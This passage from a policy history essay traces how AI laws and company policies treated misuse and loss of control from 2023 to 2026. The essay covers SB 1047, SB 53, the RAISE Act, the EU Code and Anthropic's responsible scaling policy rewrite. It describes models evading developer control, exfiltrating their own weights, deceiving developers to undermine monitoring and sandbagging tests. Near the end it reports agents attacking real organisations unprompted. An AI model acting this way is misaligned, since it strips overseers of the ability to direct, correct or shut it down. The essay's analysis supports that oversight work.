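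One early text dates from July 2023, the month of Amodei's testimony, when seven AI companies made a set of promises to the White House. They agreed to attack their own models in search of dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and what Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarise as "autonomous system control". Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that the 16 companies that eventually signed had kept their word. The average score was 53 percent, and only 17 percent for protecting model weights. (The companies had not promised to publish most of this evidence, so they may have done more than they showed.)

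### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times as many as any model at the time.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an early version of the bill, which required developers to judge, before training a model, whether it might have a "hazardous capability", meaning that it could make certain disasters much easier to cause. These included mass casualties from CBRN weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human. A developer could not start training if there was an unreasonable risk that a person, "or the covered model itself", might use such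 a capability to do critical harm, but the rule about releasing a finished model mentioned only people. The drafters had considered AI acting on its own, but they addressed it within a bill designed around misuse.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that passed in August, kept the same list of harms. Its third category covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage caused by a model that acted "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. This category is broader than loss of control, because it could include a model that robbed banks on a customer's instructions without further supervision, as well as one that ignored all instructions.

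Developers would have had to write a safety plan with tests, guard their models against theft and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would also have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, much like the kill switch Russell had asked the Senate for. But this duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to a copy that had escaped to someone else's computers.

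Descriptions of the bill differed greatly by audience. In June, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, presented it as a strong framework for oversight, given the risk of a loss of control that might end in human extinction. The committee's staff quoted FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and noted that Russell had signed it. Fortune (2024) introduced the bill to its readers as an attempt to stop people using AI for "nefarious purposes", such as cyberattacks or perfecting biological weapons.

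Some of the bill's supporters used similar language. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes a statement by AI company staff that warned of "expanded access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Both had publicly warned about losing control of AI, but the statement they signed put misuse first. A comment under Christiano's 2023 post had recommended much the same approach.

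Opponents of SB 1047 used the emphasis on misuse to argue against the bill. NetChoice, a technology trade association, published the *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), whose signatories complained that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". This objection is reasonable if AI is merely a tool, because the law usually punishes the person who misuses a tool rather than its maker. But punishing misuse doesn't address a model that does damage on its own, since there is no misuser to punish. It is also inadequate for a pandemic, because punishing the culprit afterwards would help very little.

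The bill passed by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models.

### What Russell and FLI supported

Russell had publicly backed the bill on 7 August. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) expressed "strong support" for the bill and called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it had no licensing system and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission to train a model.

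A year earlier, Russell had told the Senate that a safe AI system should be as predictable as an aircraft's autopilot. SB 1047 required developers only to take "reasonable care", which a company could have done without understanding how its model worked. Russell was evidently willing to back a law far weaker than the one he wanted, as long as he could say openly that it was a minimum. He also signed a letter by Hinton, Bengio and colleagues supporting another California bill, SB 813, which they praised as pragmatic and adaptable to changes in the technology.

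The Future of Life Institute promoted SB 1047 in its newsletter. *California's AI Safety Bill Heads to Governor's Desk* lists the bill's supporters, cites a poll in which 77 percent of Californians backed its rules, and criticises OpenAI for opposing the bill after calling for regulation.

FLI had already addressed misuse as a separate subject that February, in the policy paper *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024). The paper describes a drug-discovery program that proposed 40,000 possible toxins in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. Its evidence on language models is weaker. It relies on the MIT student experiment, which had no comparison group, and cites RAND's trial without mentioning that the trial found no uplift.

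Chaudhry and Klein recommend testing general-purpose models for their ability to help with chemical weapons, restricting the release of dangerous models' weights and keeping hazardous information out of training data. They call these measures "first steps" and also ask for two broader ones. Developers would have to register large training runs with the government, and they would be strictly liable for attacks their systems made possible, even if they had been careful. A register of training runs would be equally useful to a government worried about losing control of AI.

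In the paper, Chaudhry and Klein worry that language models could help an attacker email manufacturers, send payments and hire temporary workers for separate parts of a job. The AI in Yudkowsky's story, which kills everyone by ordering proteins through the post, uses nearly the same method with no human attacker in charge. Chaudhry and Klein want the firms that make DNA to confirm that they are corresponding with people and not with AI systems. That check would hinder an AI whether it was working for a terrorist or for itself.

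### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, exactly a year after vetoing the first, SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, called the new bill a "weaker sequel".

Its wording on loss of control is much plainer. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI laws, legislators were concerned about "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and they gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model doing one of three things:

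- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

This list leaves out some misuse that SB 1047 had covered. The vetoed bill applied to damage from any cyberattack on critical infrastructure if a model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Under SB 53, an attack in which a model broke into a power grid might fall outside the definition if a criminal closely supervised the model, because a human would have been overseeing the attack.

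SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The plan must cover the developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. This matters for loss of control because, as Barnett and Thiergart had argued, a misaligned model could do harm before its release. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

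The law does not prohibit companies from releasing dangerous models, and it drops the annual audit and the shutdown requirement. A company with a weak plan complies as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly.

New York's law changed in a similar way. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025 and named two routes to "critical harm": CBRN weapons and crimes by a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention". Developers had to consider in their tests whether the model could "evade the control of its large developer or user". They could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

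Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law closer to California's, and she signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that lawmakers kept a requirement to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when a company has good reason to believe an incident has happened.

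The final text, from the New York State Senate (2026), copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It lists evading control as one of three dangers, whereas the earlier version included it as one item in a testing procedure, but it no longer bans the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. Hochul signed this version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

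### The European Code of Practice

Loss of control features most prominently in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding obligations under the EU's AI Act. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted its safety and security chapter.

A company that signs must assess every model the chapter covers for four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking as possible causes. Before putting a model on the market, the company must decide whether each risk is acceptable. If one is not, it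 must add safeguards and assess that risk again.

Some of the Code's rules on testing match the concerns of MIRI's technical governance team. Testers must try to prevent sandbagging, and they must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. Barnett and Thiergart had set a similar but stricter condition for trusting misuse tests, that testers be better at this than the attackers. The Code has no comparable standard for a model acting on its own plan, and Barnett and Thiergart had not found one either. The Code also lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas MIRI had asked for independent experts to set or approve them.

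| Text | Other dangers named | Where loss of control appears | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, similar grave harms | Serious crimes by a model acting "with limited human oversight" | Hold back unreasonably risky models, be able to shut them down, hire an auditor |
| SB 53 (signed 2025) | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and other crimes | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days |
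| RAISE Act (final version 2026) | The same as SB 53 | The same words as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours |
| EU Code (2025) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | One of four risks that companies must always assess | Assess each risk before release and add safeguards until it is acceptable |

Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server and hurts nobody. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both listed an "escape of the model weights" among the incidents that a developer had to report, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The developer would still have to report the escape if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.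 Otherwise, it might not have to tell anyone. The EU Code's glossary partly avoids this gap by defining the exfiltration of weights to include a transfer "by the model itself".

None of these texts comes near the halt that MIRI wanted. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would at least have stopped a company from releasing a model in some circumstances. The Code's strength depends on enforcement, and its chairs doubted that the Commission was ready to enforce it. In a statement accompanying the chapter, they called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and a separate team to follow developments at the frontier. They had written the chapter for between 5 and 15 companies. But the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years.

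### The British and American institutes

While lawmakers were adding loss of control to legislation, two governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government said CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

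The British institute's publications suggest that its work on loss of control continued and probably grew after it changed its name. The new name marked a retreat from subjects such as bias more than from loss of control. Staff were already modelling how people might lose control of AI in 2024. *Engineering a Safer World*, whose author worked on this at the institute, calls the idea "slippery", easy to accept in the abstract but hard to analyse or explain to others. In April 2025, two months after the change of name, the institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself and continued work that ARC Evals had begun with GPT-4. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million. Its staff also took part in the sandbagging contest that Taylor and colleagues published that December.

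Britain still had no law for this research to support. The chairs of the EU Code admired the institute's success in hiring experts from leading AI companies, but remarked that it had no regulation to enforce. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. Ministers can fund research while experts disagree, but the disagreement makes a binding rule harder to justify.

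The American evidence is more mixed. "Demonstrable" is an awkward standard for loss of control, since MIRI had argued that nobody could really demonstrate the most worrying abilities until it was too late. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek concentrated on performance, security and censorship. But the White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, had proposed a military research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, with CAISI as a partner. Control remained on the government's research agenda, but CAISI's public testing leaned towards misuse and competition with China.

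### Why loss of control entered the texts

The order of events counts against the simplest version of Amodei's prediction, that governments would regulate misuse first and then extend the rules to loss of control. The White House promises, Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Declaration all included loss of control in 2023, and SB 1047 did by March 2024. A recital in the AI Act, adopted that year, mentions unintended problems of control and self-replicating models, and the Code's drafters cited it when they chose their four risks. NIST's 2024 draft guidance was the exception, as it covered only misuse.

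Concern about misuse did help in another way, because companies had built their responsible scaling policies (RSPs) largely around weapons and hacking, and SB 53 made such policies a legal requirement. Its findings state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an "industry best practice", though some published too little. Karnofsky had predicted that voluntary promises would lead to regulation based on whatever had worked. This happened faster than he expected, with SB 53 becoming law two years and ten days after Anthropic published the first RSP. Legislators copied the companies' practice of writing and publishing a plan, but they did not require what mattered most to Christiano, a commitment to stop if the safeguards were not ready.

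People who feared loss of control also worked to get the rules to cover it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047. Hendrycks, who directs the centre, had already written about both malicious use and rogue AIs, and the bill covered both. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the EU Code. Chaudhry and Klein credit FLI with a "central role" in discussions of how the AI Act should treat risks from AI, though this is FLI's own assessment. This pressure is the most likely reason the rules covered loss of control so early, before there was much evidence from real models.

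Models' behaviour in experiments seems to have shaped the details of later laws. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk, except in evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". Legislators probably added that exception because researchers had already produced such deception in experiments. The earlier SB 1047 had no clause about deception. The EU Code's rule on sandbagging reflects the same research. By November 2025, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, could cite duties concerning loss of control in SB 53, the EU Code and a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

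Legislators nevertheless defined the danger in terms borrowed from terrorism and industrial accidents. In California and New York, a model that evades control poses a catastrophic risk only if it could cause many casualties or enormous damage in a single incident. That definition fits Yudkowsky's sudden disaster well enough, but not the gradual handover of work to machines that Christiano described to Filan, which may never produce a single incident to report. The EU Code's definition comes closer to describing that handover because it depends on whether people can still direct, modify or shut down a model.

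## The bioweapon thresholds are reached and the commitments are rewritten, 2025–2026

In May 2025, while legislators in California and New York were still working on their bills, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter safeguards that its responsible scaling policy (RSP) required for models that might substantially help people make biological weapons. The risk of such help was the policy's first important threshold. Nine months later Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, led the rewrite.

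### The decision to activate ASL-3

Anthropic later explained that Claude Opus 4 had done so well in tests that the company could no longer confidently rule out the model helping people with a basic scientific education to develop CBRN weapons. It added the safeguards as a precaution, without claiming to have shown that the model was dangerous. Karnofsky had recommended such precautions in 2024 for models that came near a tripwire.

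One of Anthropic's tests was an uplift trial, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Groups this small can reveal only a large effect, but FLI listed no such trial at all for the six other companies it compared. (OpenAI had run one on GPT-4, by then an old model.)

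The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. According to Anthropic (2026), some other companies later added similar bioweapon classifiers.

ASL-3 also required better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic made this standard easier to meet in the same month that it activated it. On 14 May, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered insiders who were either sophisticated or working for a state. Previously, the only explicit exception had been for insiders who were both. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Karnofsky later wrote that some people had thought the standard meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available.

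### What the biology tests found

By early 2025, models were beating specialists at written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virus research. Some questions include images, and a question can have several right answers. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

Beginners could use this knowledge, at least on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, roughly quadrupling the odds of a right answer. The exception was a long virology exercise, in which the group with AI scored 0.53 and the group without it scored 0.58. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants probably didn't need a model to find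 it.

Neither result showed whether a beginner could do the laboratory work. Anthropic had supported a large trial to find out, and in February 2026 Karnofsky said the results were forthcoming. He probably meant the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had published six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), since Anthropic's staff had helped design it.

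Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours each weekday. Of the participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

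Three core tasks imitated the main steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. They were given no protocol and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Two further tasks tested whether they could measure small volumes of liquid and the amount of RNA in a sample.

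Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. That gap just missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps.

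The trial was too small for work this difficult. Its designers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the core result is consistent with AI either cutting beginners' success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

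In the chat logs, models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and beginners did not know enough to notice, which may help explain why expert answers did not lead to expert work. Forty percent of the AI group also never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI had helped them less, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

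In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn doubted that a lack of knowledge was what stopped people from making bioweapons, and these results give that doubt some support. But they do not show that newer models are harmless, or that trained people would gain as little from AI. In a trial Anthropic reported in 2026, 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

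A large uplift in the laboratory may bring a smaller proportional rise in the danger to the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

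### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP. Anthropic had introduced the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

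| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Implied promise to pause, with an escape clause | No promise to pause |
| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting weights from theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that could replace a junior AI researcher | Anthropic must argue that it has dealt with the risks | No separate threshold |
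| Publication | Mainly reports on individual models | Overall risk reports every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of non-binding goals |

Anthropic said the old thresholds had not produced the agreement about risk it had hoped for. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had appeared by the time they ended. Governments were prioritising competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for higher thresholds might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable states.

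*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how the escape clause widened. The first RSP allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed this if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the third, Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and will add the more demanding safeguards if others do too, or if it has a clear lead.

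Version 3.0 gave loss of control more prominence but removed the promise to pause. It added a category for sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, such as a model that manipulates the training of its successors. It dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a formal category. The laws in California and New York had also named loss of control more clearly while requiring less of companies.

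### Karnofsky and the "grey zone"

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began arguing for these changes the next month. On the day the new policy came out, he published a long defence of it and took significant responsibility for the result. He was defending his employer, and his wife was its president, but he was unusually open about what had gone wrong.

Karnofsky wrote that RSPs were originally meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He thought the first aim had partly succeeded. Anthropic's researchers had prioritized classifiers largely because the RSP put pressure on them to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The work also needed engineers to keep the classifiers fast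 and cheap to run, staff to handle complaints about harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and cooperation from the partners who offered the models on other platforms. Karnofsky thought that without a public commitment, too many of these people would have had other priorities.

Karnofsky conceded, however, that helping novices make chemical and biological weapons was not in the "maximal-stakes category" that he expected his readers to care about most. He hoped that what Anthropic had learned would help it defend against worse kinds of misuse later, but he was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort. He was more doubtful about security. The RSP had led Anthropic to limit how fast data could leave its computers, which makes it harder to steal a model's large files. He thought this was a reasonable bet but feared that it had drawn attention away from many duller improvements.

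Karnofsky saw some success with the third aim, since companies had acknowledged greater risks and strengthened their safeguards as models did better in tests. But he thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a company would reach early enough to avoid causing serious danger but late enough to persuade governments to act. The biological threshold had not worked like that. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite much further work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He called the gap between these two points the "grey zone" and expected Anthropic to stay in it for a long time.

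The grey zone weakens Christiano's 2023 case. Anthropic's threshold did trigger early, as he had predicted, but the tenfold reduction in risk he hoped for also depended on clear warnings. If a clear warning leads to a good response 95 percent of the time, but only an illustrative 30 percent of potential catastrophes come with one, about 72 percent of the original risk remains (1 − 0.3 × 0.95).

Karnofsky also thought the higher thresholds had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. They appeared to require protection against state-backed attacks, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready except to pause, perhaps for years, or to restrict models so severely that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have badly damaged Anthropic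 and, he thought, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Anthropic made one such decision on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher and so did not cross the threshold for automated AI research. It admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Barnett and Thiergart had worried that models would hide their abilities from testers, while Karnofsky was describing testers who had a reason not to find those abilities.

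He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to commit in advance to pausing alone. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a lone pause would make the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He believed some of those rivals would treat it as an opportunity. He could still imagine circumstances in which a lone pause would be right, but he doubted that anyone could define them beforehand.

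Karnofsky still wanted regulation and agreed that "we can't leave this up to the companies". He favoured rules modelled on drug approval, under which developers would have to show that their systems were safe. But he had seen lawmakers take most interest in measures that companies already used and that did not slow them down. He now hoped that companies would develop a set of such measures that governments could make compulsory.

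### Was it a broken promise?

Yudkowsky responded that if he had ever given Anthropic's policy the "tiniest credence", he would probably feel betrayed. He asked people to stop being surprised each time he proved "right to call it empty".

A commenter who had searched and found nothing then asked where he had called it that before the event. In one post, Yudkowsky had called it a "less dignified way to die" if a company failed to keep testing an AI as it grew more capable, and asked whether any company besides Anthropic would take this up. MIRI had argued in its papers on testing that tests could not prove a model safe, but that is a weaker claim than calling a policy empty. Another commenter recalled Yudkowsky making such predictions to Anthropic staff at a conference in 2024, in front of perhaps thirty people. The first commenter accepted that those who had been in the room should give him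 credit, and offered to do the same if several of them confirmed it. Others could not easily know exactly what he had predicted or how confidently.

MIRI had made a similar forecast in writing. Bourgon warned in 2023 that the profits would be very hard to resist, and Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that a company near a red line might call the science of testing too immature to justify stopping. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to give definite answers, and it withdrew the implied promise to pause. This supports MIRI's view of the incentives, but it does not show that the policy had no effect, since Anthropic had built safeguards that Karnofsky thought it would not have built without the policy.

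Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complained in more detail that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. "From this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent," he wrote. He gave the company credit for admitting the change before it had to act on it, and he did not think it should pause merely because it had once said it would. But he argued that anyone who makes a mistaken promise should still face consequences for breaking it.

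Anthropic's defenders could reply that the old policy always had an escape clause, and that Karnofsky had publicly recommended such clauses since 2023. Mowshowitz answered that the old clause applied only if a rival went first, whereas the new policy allowed Anthropic to be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it recommended to others. The company's own account supports him. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change by describing a world in which careful developers pause and careless ones continue, but concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

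The dispute was also about what Anthropic's staff had told people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company's future decisions. He said Karnofsky, by contrast, had been clear and consistent with him. Karnofsky agreed that the policy had easily given the impression that it was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Hubinger, who had defended RSPs in 2023 as pauses done right, said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, and that he had never promised they wouldn't move. He said people should now put less faith in RSPs, because the case for them had depended on their leading to regulation, which he considered extremely unlikely.

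Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then came round to it. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. If it had kept the promise and later used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to pretend that its own models added little risk, so they preferred an open admission. But they feared that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing anything in return. They also thought that if the real problem was competition, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bound everyone. Mowshowitz, too, complained that the company's leaders had rarely explained the situation with enough urgency.

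### After the rewrite

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

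By then the policy had two biological thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists for a well-funded team trying to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher threshold, but it was now unclear whether a model had reached that threshold, as it had been earlier with the lower one. Critics objected that the judgment relied heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed help with chemical weapons.

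The new reports did expose Anthropic to criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on automated research, where Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers, according to a later report in The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. That figure covers all their conversations and does not show how many were dangerous. The classifiers were still off on those platforms when Karnofsky described protection against jailbreaks as a partial success of the RSP.

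In September 2026 Anthropic described several kinds of misuse it had detected, including possible work on biological weapons. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the findings beforehand, called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. According to WDBO, Anthropic said it had aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices because the models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The uplift trials had also concentrated on novices. If Weber is right, some of the people who most wanted help already had training and government support.

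### Misuse thresholds as a step toward regulation

The biological threshold gave Anthropic a reason to build defences before anyone had proved they were necessary. The company found that it could run them at a reasonable cost, and others built similar ones. Legislators who wanted to require bioweapon classifiers from every leading developer could now point to working examples. Publishing a safety framework, once voluntary, had already become a legal duty. On this reading, Karnofsky's 2024 plan was working, though more slowly and modestly than he had hoped.

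The opposing case is that governments adopted the parts of the plan that burdened companies least. Neither California nor New York requires a particular safeguard against bioweapons, and Karnofsky himself saw no law close to passing that would require a pause in defined circumstances. Anthropic withdrew its own implied promise to pause before that promise had ever led to a pause. One critic, commenting after version 3.0 came out, thought the company was missing an opportunity. Its models were approaching real danger, so it could be warning everyone that no company was able to measure that danger properly, and asking for government action or an agreement among the leading developers. The critic also thought Anthropic had little right to complain about the lack of consensus, because it had done so little to build one.

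Much of the disagreement is about how to act when a test result is unclear. Suppose a set of classifiers costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100. It is worth having if the chance of that loss is above 1 percent, so weak evidence is enough. If a pause costs 50 units and would prevent the same loss, the chance has to be above 50 percent, and a company with an unclear result will carry on. People who fear loss of control reply that the loss in their case is human extinction, so even a small chance justifies a very expensive pause. Karnofsky answers that a pause by one company would prevent very little of that loss, because its rivals would continue. His argument does not apply to the enforced international halt that MIRI wanted.

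## Cyber tests in 2026 and the renewed concern about loss of control

The biology tests had left Anthropic unable to show whether its models were dangerous or safe. Cyber tests gave clearer results in 2026 because a model can carry out an entire attack on a practice network, so testers don't have to guess its abilities from a quiz or a written plan. By December, OpenAI's newest models were breaking into the hardest network that British government testers had built. But in July, AI agents taking two other cyber tests had attacked real organisations without being told to.

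### How Britain measures hacking ability

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots and moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time.

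Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model starts with some access and must try to gain full control. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours.

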